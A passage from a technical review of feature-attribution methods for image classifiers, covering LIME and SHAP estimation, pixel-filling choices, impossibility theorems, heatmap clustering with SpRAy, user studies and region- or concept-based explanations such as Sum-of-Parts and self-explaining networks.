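Removal-based methods also estimate their scores from a limited number of altered images. If LIME gave each pixel of a 224×224 photograph its own weight, it would have 50,176 weights to estimate. With 1,000 altered copies, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the network's outputs exactly. A penalty on large weights would select one set, but the others would fit the data equally well.

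Superpixels reduce the number of unknowns, though even 200 can be too many. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* that LIME keeps each superpixel visible with a probability of one half. With 200 superpixels, about 95 per cent of the copies show between 86 and 114 of them, and practically none resemble the original. If the network gives all these half-hidden copies nearly the same score, the linear model has almost no variation to fit. For a photograph of a hyena, the linear model's weights became smaller and more uniform as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200.

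The two 100-pixel detectors are extreme cases of this. A copy that shows a random half of the pixels almost never triggers the first detector and almost always triggers the second. With 1,000 copies, LIME would produce a blank map for both.

Rashid and colleagues propose varying the share of superpixels left visible in each copy, anywhere from none to all, and reweighting the copies to correct for the change. In tests on 150 ImageNet photographs, the network's outputs covered more of their possible range, and the superpixels' weights differed more from one another. Some of those differences may be noise. With 50 superpixels, the correction gives a copy with 45 visible about 60 million times less weight than one with 25 visible, so the fit still depends almost entirely on copies with about half their superpixels visible, and there are now fewer of them. By the usual formula for effective sample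 size, 1,000 reweighted copies with 200 superpixels are equivalent to only about 125 equally weighted ones. But noise probably doesn't explain all the differences, because the hyena maps, each averaged over ten runs, kept highlighting the same spot.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measures how much LIME's results vary between runs by explaining each of 100 images ten times with the same superpixels. Agreement between the rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest average weights averaged 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. This figure covers only those ten superpixels, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the map. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's maps often changed with the random seed and with the number of copies. Using adversarially trained networks did not consistently make the maps more stable, perhaps because adversarial training protects against small changes to pixels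 but not against hiding whole superpixels.

Because SHAP's exact scores, called Shapley values, require every possible set of features, a common shortcut is to reveal the features one at a time in a random order, record how much each one raises the output, and average over many orders. For a linear model, one order is enough. For a detector that needs every feature, only the last feature in each order gets any credit. Reducing the typical error to 10 per cent of a feature's score then takes about $100d$ orders of $d$ steps each, or $100d^2$ runs of the network:

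| Features | Sets needed for exact values | Runs for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 patches | 65,536 | about 25,000 |
| 784 pixels (28×28) | about $10^{236}$ | 61 million |
| 50,176 pixels (224×224) | about $10^{15{,}104}$ | 250 billion |

Estimating a gradient takes less computation, but is still difficult at the level of pixels. In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2023) estimate gradients without access to the network's internals by adding random noise to the pixels and observing how the output changes. They write that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the size of the input, which seems too pessimistic for a gradient. For a linear model and $d$ noise values, $m$ queries give an error of at least about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the length of the gradient, so $m$ only needs to grow in proportion to $d$. Even so, with the 5,000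 queries they used and one noise value per pixel, the error would be at least 0.4 times the gradient's length for a 28×28 digit and 4.2 times for a 299×299 photograph.

Redundancy causes a further problem, because noise in individual pixels rarely hides a whole feature, so the output may barely change. To address this, Cai and Wunder draw the noise on a coarser grid, such as 80×80, and enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image. They accept that this can make the map less precise.

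### Scores for pairs and faster estimates

One way to describe joint effects is to score pairs of features as well as single ones. Let $\nu(T)$ be the output when only the features in $T$ are visible. The interaction of features $i$ and $j$ is what they add together beyond what they add separately:

$$\nu(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all sets $T$ of other features. For every pair of pixels, the index is +1/99 for the detector that needs all 100 and −1/99 for the detector that needs only one. Pair scores therefore distinguish the two detectors, which single-pixel scores cannot do. The drawback is that a 224×224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels to score.

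Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, make such scores cheaper to estimate. Their method, ProxySHAP, runs the network on a sample of feature sets and trains a collection of decision trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly, which takes far less time than trying every set. An optional correction estimates the interactions that the trees missed. For interactions among up to $k$ features, with $k$ at least 2, the proven limit on the correction's variance grows as

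$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of sampled sets. The researchers recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods across 54 datasets, and it also ran on problems with more than 1,000 features. But checking an estimate for an image model requires exact values, which the researchers computed by brute force only for up to 25 features. For CLIP, they explained 200 pairs of pictures and captions, using 1,000 to 100,000 runs of the model. Each pair had about 60 to 72 features, counting both image patches and pieces of text, so they had no exact values for comparison. Instead, they tested how well the scores predicted the effects of inserting and deleting features.

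*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) estimates scores for individual features faster by using the cancellation of even-order interactions in the Shapley formula. In the encoding where this holds, the two 100-pixel detectors differ only in their even-order interactions and a constant, so their Shapley values must be the same. The estimator's image test divides each photograph into a 4×4 grid, giving 16 features, which is few enough to compute exact values. Faster estimation has made it practical to compute interactions between patches, but these tests use far fewer features than a photograph has pixels.

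### What to put in place of a hidden pixel

A photograph with black or grey holes is unlike anything in most training sets. The drop in the score may therefore partly reflect how the network reacts to the holes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three ways of filling the gap:

- Baseline filling uses fixed values, such as black.
- Marginal filling uses values from other images, whatever the visible pixels look like.
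- Conditional filling uses values that are realistic given the visible pixels.

Two of the earlier two-pixel models, $x_1 + x_2$ and $101x_1 - 99x_2$, both give 1 for the image (0.5, 0.5). If we black out the second pixel, the first model's output falls to 0.5 and the second's rises to 50.5, so occlusion gives this pixel a score of 0.5 in one model and −49.5 in the other. Conditional filling would copy the visible pixel into the gap, and both outputs would stay at 1.

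Lin and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that two models differ by at most $\Delta$ on realistic images, that no output is larger than $B$ in size, and that a filled-in image is realistic with probability $Q$. For any set of visible pixels, the models' outputs after filling then differ by at most

$$Q\,\Delta + 2B\,(1 - Q)$$

Conditional filling makes $Q$ equal to 1, so models that agree on realistic images get the same explanation. With the other two methods, $Q$ can be close to 0, and the limit then provides no guarantee.

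Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a related result for SHAP with marginal filling. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions the model might otherwise make on other data. In their example, two features are always equal in real data, and the model is constant within each cell of a grid and averages zero. Models that make quite different predictions on real data can then have the same SHAP scores, because their behaviour on unrealistic inputs can be adjusted to compensate, so the scores are uninformative.

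Conditional filling is difficult to estimate, and the guarantees above assume that it is exact. It also makes redundancy more visible in occlusion maps, because if a pixel's neighbours determine its value, the filling restores the pixel and its score is zero.

Conditional filling also has a weaker guarantee against small changes to the image. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the same limit holds after baseline or marginal filling, but conditional filling raises it to $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest absolute value the output can take, and $M$ measures how fast the realistic fillings change when the visible pixels do. For two normally distributed pixels with variance 1, $M$ is 0 if they are independent and 5 if their correlation is 0.99. With $B = 1$, the limit for the correlated pixels is $L + 10$.

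In that example, however, the true limit is much lower. Changing the visible pixel by one unit shifts the filling by only 0.99, so the output can change by at most about $1.41L$. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often too conservative. In their experiments, penalizing large weights during training made Shapley explanations more stable on wine-quality data with all three kinds of filling, and on handwritten digits with baseline filling.

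How hidden superpixels are filled also affects LIME's sampling. When Rashid and colleagues explained a photograph of an indigo bunting, filling superpixels with black produced outputs across the whole range, while filling each with its own average colour left most outputs high. More realistic filling did not make the results more repeatable in *Inpainting Insights*, where agreement between runs was 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants that paint in the hidden parts and 0.889 for ordinary LIME.

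### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even exact scores may not answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions about a model's behaviour near one input, such as whether raising a feature's value would raise the output.

The difficulty arises even in a model with one input. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Suppose the input is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. One function starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 at 0.5. Another also starts at 0, but rises to 1.2 at 0.4 and then falls to 1 at 0.5. The input gets a score of 1 under both functions, but raising it slightly would increase the first function's output and reduce the second's.

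The theorem covers any rule for answering such a question from the feature's score. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour in the worst case among models that have it, and specificity is its chance of correctly ruling it out in the worst case among models that do not. Under the theorem's conditions,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing by coin flip already achieves 1. The result has three conditions:

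- The method must be complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models must include enough piecewise linear functions, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks.

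The limitation comes from using a comparison with a distant baseline to answer a question about local behaviour. It can arise even in low dimensions and without joint effects. The theorem also extends to groups of features, so scoring larger units does not avoid the limitation.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the methods fail on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and tested whether the scores could predict the direction of the effect and whether it would be unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were also close to random guessing.

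The image result may partly reflect how little one pixel affects the output. When the researchers tried much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change. They also tested only ten pixels per image, and their SHAP scores for images came from hiding groups of pixels rather than single ones.

The theorems still allow some explanations to be informative. Plain gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative about a wider neighbourhood if both their size and their rate of change have known limits. They also prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Their theory is for tabular data, and they leave its consequences for image classifiers to future work.

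A user can also skip the scores and query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5 per cent can move it by more than 1 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and by the same calculation 100 pixels would need about $10^{40}$. A user who already suspects the watermark can remove all of it and run the network once more, although this tests only that one change.

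## Why pixel maps are hard to analyse across images

A cue that the classifier relies on should keep turning up across heatmaps, so looking through many of them might reveal one that nobody suspected, such as a watermark. But heatmaps of different photographs are hard to compare because a pixel's position has no fixed meaning.

### The same pixel shows different things

In a table of patient data, the blood pressure column holds the same measurement for every patient, so averaging its attribution scores over 1,000 patients shows how much blood pressure typically mattered to the model. The pixel at row 112, column 112 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so its average score mixes unrelated things.

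Suppose a classifier recognises foxes only by an ear, which covers 20×20 pixels and can be anywhere in a 224×224 photograph. Any given pixel then shows the ear in about 0.8 per cent of the photographs. The average of the maps across all the photographs is therefore almost uniform, even though each map highlights the ear.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the average of the network's heatmaps just highlights the centre of the image.

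One way around the problem is to ignore position. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) takes classifiers that separate real photographs from the output of one image generator, and adds up the sizes of their Integrated Gradients scores. The totals tended to be larger for generators whose pictures people found harder to tell from real ones. These totals are easy to compare, but they don't show what distinguished the generated pictures from real ones.

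### Inputs that line up

Averaging pixel maps across images works better when each position means roughly the same thing in every image. In a set of centred handwritten digits, for example, the middle of a 0 is nearly always empty, so an average map can show whether that gap matters to the classifier. Medical researchers align scans in a similar way using registration, which warps each patient's scan to fit a standard template.

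*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on 1,980 registered brain scans to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. Removing the skull, a common preparation step, raised accuracy from 71 to 82 per cent. In the averaged LRP maps, relevance was then concentrated along the outline of the brain.

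The average map did not reveal whether the networks used the shape of the brain or the contrast between grey and white matter. The researchers therefore reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast but keeps the shape, and trained new networks. With the skull removed from the scans, the new networks reached 78 to 82 per cent, so shape is nearly enough on its own. The original networks may still have used contrast, since a network can use a cue it doesn't need. The areas with the top 10 per cent of relevance also overlapped by only 15 to 17 per cent between the original and the new networks.

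Tinauer and colleagues call the reliance on the outline a shortcut. But brain shrinkage is an established sign of Alzheimer's, so some doctors might think it reasonable to use the outline. Deciding whether it is a shortcut takes medical knowledge that a heatmap doesn't contain.

### Where but not what

A highlighted patch shows which part of the image influenced the classifier, but not whether its colour, texture or shape mattered. If one hospital's tissue slides are pinkish and another's are purplish, heatmaps for a classifier that relies on this tint and one that relies on cell shape could both highlight the cells. Gradient maps start with separate scores for red, green and blue, which might hint at whether colour mattered, but most heatmaps merge these scores into one number per pixel.

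Some cues fill the whole picture. If a classifier's score is the average redness of $n$ pixels, the gradient for every red value is $1/n$, so the map is flat. The map is correct, but a user would probably think the method had failed. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses heatmaps to check what a classifier relies on in pictures of birds, skin lesions and faces. It leaves out two sets of digit images because their misleading cue is a global property, such as colour, and has no region to highlight.

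Tests of heatmaps often check only location. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which 200 people looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. A map can pass this test without indicating which property of the object mattered.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Instead of averaging all the heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues sort them into groups of similar ones. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, computes an LRP map for every image, shrinks the maps to the same small size and measures how similar they are. A common formula for the similarity of two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

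$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar. The method then looks for groups of maps that are similar to one another but not to the rest. It does this with the eigenvalues of the matrix $I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each map's total similarity to the others. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero. A few values near zero followed by a jump therefore suggest how many groups there are.

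Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For the class "horse", they found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted a line of text naming the picture's source, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

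The researchers had already spotted the text by looking at individual heatmaps. SpRAy also found a cue they had missed when inspecting the maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square. This padding was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

Both cues have a fairly fixed place in the picture, which suits a method that compares maps position by position. If two maps highlight areas that do not overlap,

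$$\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 = \lVert h_i \rVert^2 + \lVert h_j \rVert^2$$

whatever those areas show. An ear on the left is then as different from an ear on the right as it is from a fence on the right. This is probably why the source text formed two groups, since it lands in different places when upright and wide pictures are shrunk to the same shape.

SpRAy also leaves much of the work to a person, who has to identify what the maps in a group have in common, judge whether it is a legitimate cue, and edit images to confirm any suspicion.

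In a retest, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that even the grouping needed human help. They trained networks on small datasets in which a misleading cue nearly always went with one class, then used SpRAy to label each image as having the cue or not. They made two versions of most datasets, with the cue distributed differently in each. The table gives the accuracy of the labels in the group of images where it was lowest.

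| Task | Misleading cue | Worst label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 82% and 98% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Colour tint of the hospital | 65%; other version partly unusable |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 63% (one version) |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 20%; other version unusable |
| Blond hair | Gender | unusable in both versions |

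Standard clustering algorithms almost never sorted the maps into usable groups. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They tried many settings and knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results. In one set of tissue slides, the maps grouped by a black bar that covered part of some images. In the hair task, the faces often grouped by background colour instead of gender.

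This was a harder test than the horse photographs because, in most of the datasets, only 10 of the 1,000 images belonged to each rare combination of class and cue. But the researchers had the advantage of using maps from the network's internal layers, where separate channels tend to respond to different features. Clear-looking heatmaps did not reliably lead to good groups, and less tidy ones often worked very well on the squares.

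### Different methods pick different pixels

Comparing maps is also difficult for a single prediction, because different methods can put different pixels first. Take a model with three pixels:

$$S = 3a + 0.8b + \min(1,\, 2c)$$

For $a = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, three common methods each choose a different pixel as the most important:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | **3** | 0.8 | 0 |
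| Gradient×input | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.3 | 0.8 | **1** |

The score is most sensitive to small changes in $a$, but $c$ contributes the most compared with a black image. Gradient×input misses $c$ because the score stops rising once $c$ reaches 0.5. Users who don't know what each method measures may be tempted to trust the map that looks most plausible.

A model can also predict people's judgements accurately without showing how people make them. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be, and explained the models with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks pixels at several scales. For most of the accurate networks, the maps were usually stable across random seeds. Maps vary a lot between networks trained from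 scratch, but here the researchers trained only a small added component. Even with stable maps, they conclude that good predictions did not identify which cues people use. VGG networks, for example, did well mainly by tracking image quality.

### What people can do with the maps

A heatmap might still be useful if it helps people predict what the classifier will do or catch its mistakes. Several groups have tested this by comparing people who see heatmaps with people who don't.

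Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph with the network's predicted label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap or three similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

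| Extra information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation, which finds the pixels that best preserve the score | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

None of the heatmaps made much difference on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Two thirds of the images had wrong labels, many because the researchers had altered them to fool the network. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group scored on dogs.

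The maps did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs. People scored 84.8 per cent without a map and up to 88.8 per cent with one, when the results were weighted to match how often the network is right in practice. But the map of the eye-catching object also helped, so at least some of the benefit did not come from explaining the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include pixel gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful.

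*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable, with nearly 1,000 participants. People found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible predictions, with the class names hidden, they picked the correct one only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

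Heatmaps were more useful in some of the experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which had 1,150 participants. People first studied example images with the classifier's predictions, with or without heatmaps. They then predicted its output for new images without heatmaps, so the earlier heatmaps could help only by teaching them something general. The table shows the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by that of people who trained without them, averaged over three sessions. A value above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

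| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaf types | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so knowing which part of the image it used largely explained its predictions. Non-experts found the leaves hard to tell apart, and the maps could show them which parts to compare. No heatmap helped in the ImageNet task, where the classifier had misclassified half the images. When a network confuses two similar animals, the map may highlight the same animal whether the prediction is right or wrong.

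Even the pixel gradient helped participants in two of the three tasks, so a noisy map can still be useful. They saw many examples and may have needed only a rough pattern. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

Results in the wider literature are also mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55 per cent reported some benefit, 70 per cent reported some result with no effect, and 30 per cent reported some harm. The figures overlap because one study can report several results. They are better evidence about coarse heatmaps than about pixel-level ones, since 57 per cent of all 68 studies used Grad-CAM and only 15 per cent used Integrated Gradients.

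Heatmaps helped most consistently with finding biases and bugs. For example, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, although they did not reject it completely. Heatmaps also helped as feedback for people learning to tell similar categories apart. They rarely helped people, including medical experts, to classify images themselves. In one of the medical studies, heatmaps led experts to see disease in healthy images.

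In the 2026 chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps also added almost nothing to an automatic error detector. Some recent user studies measure opinions instead of performance. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Müller found that people often like heatmaps that do not improve their decisions, so such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

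### Finding a planted trigger

Researchers can more easily check whether a heatmap highlights a hidden cue if they plant the cue themselves. They can train a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the picture, so they know what a good heatmap should highlight. In a test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023), most attribution methods did no better than a blank map.

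A blank map can have a lower average error than a map that clearly shows the trigger, because it is right about every pixel outside the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 8 per cent of the picture, and a perfect map would score its pixels 1 and all others 0. The blank map's average error is then 0.08 per pixel. A map that scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.1 has an average error of 0.092, although a person would see the trigger at once. A method can therefore fail to beat the blank map either because it misses the trigger or because it spreads faint noise over the rest of the picture.

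## Replacing pixels with regions, groups and concepts

Scores for regions, groups of patches, or concepts such as strokes and textures may be clearer and more stable than scores for single pixels. These larger units help with some of the failures of pixel-level explanations, but others recur in a different form.

### Averaging the scores in a region

The simplest way to score a region is to average the scores of its pixels. If a 224×224 photograph has 200 superpixels, each contains about 250 pixels. When every pixel's score includes independent random noise, averaging 250 of them makes the noise about $\sqrt{250} \approx 16$ times smaller. But the noise in neighbouring scores is probably related, because convolutions spread it over several pixels. If the noise in any two of a region's $n$ scores has correlation $\rho$, averaging multiplies the noise by

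$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $n = 250$, this is 0.32, so the noise is only about 3 times smaller, and larger regions would hardly reduce it further.

Averaging can also cancel out the signal. The average gradient in a region measures how the class score changes if all the region's pixels get brighter by the same amount. A zebra classifier might respond to bright stripes with dark gaps between them, so its gradients would be positive on the stripes and negative in the gaps. Their average would be close to zero, even if the region matters a lot. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but then the noise no longer cancels out either.

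*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* examines how averaging affects maps from separately trained networks. If $e$ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two maps, averaging both over the same regions $S$ reduces the squared distance between them by exactly

$$\sum_S |S| \cdot \mathrm{Var}_S(e)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_S(e)$ is the variance of the difference within a region. Averaging therefore never moves two maps further apart, but it removes only the disagreement within regions. This is true of any fixed division of the picture, including a random one, so it is not an argument for superpixels in particular.

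The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet they compared two ready-made copies of EfficientNet-B0. For almost all explanation methods, the pixel maps from different networks had little in common. The superpixel maps were clearly more alike on a measure that compares local patterns of light and dark. Some of this similarity comes from using the same superpixels in both maps, which gives them the same outlines and flat areas even if the scores are unrelated.

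Using superpixels reduces faithfulness only slightly. The researchers deleted or revealed pixels in order of attribution on 200 ImageNet photographs, and the table gives the average probability of the predicted class, in per cent, as they did so. A lower probability is better for deleting and a higher one for revealing.

| Unit | Pixel gradient, deleting | Pixel gradient, revealing | Integrated Gradients, deleting | Integrated Gradients, revealing |
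|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 60.5 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 13.4 | 64.4 |
| Square patches | 21.4 | 58.0 | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 21.2 | 49.3 |

Superpixels did better than square patches or random groups of pixels, so grouping pixels along the outlines in the picture helps. In tests that reveal parts of the image, their advantage over single pixels may come partly from the test itself, since a whole region looks more like part of a photograph than scattered pixels do.

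Superpixels that were too large made the maps both less stable and less faithful. The researchers recommend 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per picture, or about 25 to 50 pixels each. At that size, averaging reduces independent noise by a factor of only 5 to 7, rather than 16.

They leave the effects of small image changes to future work. Superpixels may add some instability of their own, because a slight change in colour can move their boundaries. Scoring superpixels also didn't make LIME stable on handwritten digits.

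### Groups that a network learns

Superpixels follow the colours in a picture, which need not match what a network uses together. You and colleagues, whose theory of joint effects favours scoring groups, built a system called Sum-of-Parts that learns its groups from the classification task:

1. An attention module selects up to 20 groups of patches, each covering a fifth of the picture.
2. An existing classifier makes a separate prediction from each group, with the rest of the picture hidden.
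3. A second attention module gives each group a weight, which can be zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum.

The groups' contributions add up exactly to the output, so there is nothing to estimate. These are some of the results on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which people have outlined the objects:

| Model | Error | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 9.7% | – |
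| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.63 |
| Transformer shown the top fifth of patches by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.39 |
| Transformer shown the top fifth of patches by LIME | 32.7% | 0.36 |
| BagNet, which adds up predictions from fixed patches | 50.1% | 0.31 |

Sum-of-Parts also scored best when the researchers revealed patches in order of importance (0.930, against 0.878 for SHAP) and when they deleted patches (0.109, where lower is better).

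The comparison with SHAP and LIME is uneven because each of them supplied one group, while Sum-of-Parts could use 20. The error of Sum-of-Parts stopped improving at about five groups. With two groups, its error was 6 percentage points higher, at roughly 33 per cent, which is no better than with a single group chosen by LIME or SHAP.

A learned choice of patches could also reveal the class by itself, as the scattered pixels might have done in the experiment by Carter and colleagues. To check for this, You and colleagues trained a network to predict the class from the shapes of the groups alone, and it did no better than chance.

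The main drawback is lower accuracy, since the error rate nearly triples. The explanation also describes the new model, not the transformer that someone may already be using. Within a group, the classifier is as opaque as before, so a user learns which patches it received but not what mattered in them. Because a patch is either in a group or out of it, a small change to the image could move patches in or out.

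Learned groups can be easier than pixels to compare across images if experts can sort them by content. Weiqiu You and colleagues applied Sum-of-Parts to simulated maps of matter in the universe and sorted the groups into voids, which contain little matter, and dense clusters. Voids contributed 50.7 per cent on average to predictions of the overall density of matter, and 41.5 per cent to predictions of how unevenly it is spread.

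### A network that predicts from concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola go further and have the network compute its prediction from concepts. Their self-explaining network has the form

$$f(x) = \theta(x) \cdot h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The concept encoder $h$ turns the image into a small number $k$ of values, each measuring how strongly one concept is present. A second network, $\theta$, gives each concept a weight for this particular image. The explanation lists the values and the weights.

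Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \big\rVert + \xi\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first is the usual classification loss. The second is a stability penalty, in which $J_h$ contains the rates at which the concept values change as the pixels change. If the weights were constant, as in a linear model, the gradient of $f$ would be exactly $\theta^{\top} J_h$ and the penalty would be zero. When the weights vary, the product rule turns the penalty into

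$$\Big\lVert \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla \theta_i(x) \Big\rVert$$

DAVE drops a similar term from each layer of a transformer, whereas the training here is designed to make it small. The third term, the reconstruction loss, trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the concept values, which forces those values to keep the relevant information. The training also favours using few concepts per image.

The penalty encourages stable weights but does not guarantee them. For example, if the score is the larger of two concept values, $f = \max(h_1, h_2)$, the weights are (1, 0) when the first value is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. The penalty is zero on either side of a tie, yet the weights swap when the values change from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51). The weights from a real $\theta$ network cannot jump like this, but they can change very steeply.

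On MNIST, the self-explaining network was 99.11 per cent accurate without the penalty and 98.7 per cent accurate with the strongest penalty tried. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56 per cent, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of its size, though Carter and colleagues' ResNet18 reached 95.2. On the COMPAS criminal-risk records it scored 82.02 per cent, compared with 78.54 for logistic regression. But in that test the researchers used the original inputs as the concepts, setting $h(x) = x$, so the result is not evidence about learned concepts.

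Users see each learned concept as a few training images in which it is strongest. One MNIST concept seems to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. The network misclassified one CIFAR-10 deer as a ship, and the explanation suggests that the blue background counted against "deer". A heatmap could have highlighted the background but could not have shown that its colour mattered.

In return, users lose the exact location and have to work out for themselves what the sample images have in common. They also cannot see where the weights come from, because the $\theta$ network that produces them receives the whole image and is designed to do most of the model's computation.

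### A stability score with two denominators

In the researchers' tests, self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods. But the two kinds of explanation had different scores. For the pixel methods, the researchers used the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides by the change in the pixels. For self-explaining networks, they divided by the change in the concept values instead:

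$$\frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x') \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert}$$

With learned concepts, the self-explaining network's score is not directly comparable with the other methods' scores, because it divides the change in the weights by the change in the concept values instead of the change in the pixels. If a slight change to the image moves the pixels by 0.1, the concept values by 1 and the weights by 0.5, the network scores 0.5, but it would score 5 if measured against the pixels. An encoder that is oversensitive to tiny changes therefore makes the explanation look more stable. Multiplying every concept value by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 also makes the score 100 times smaller, without changing the prediction.

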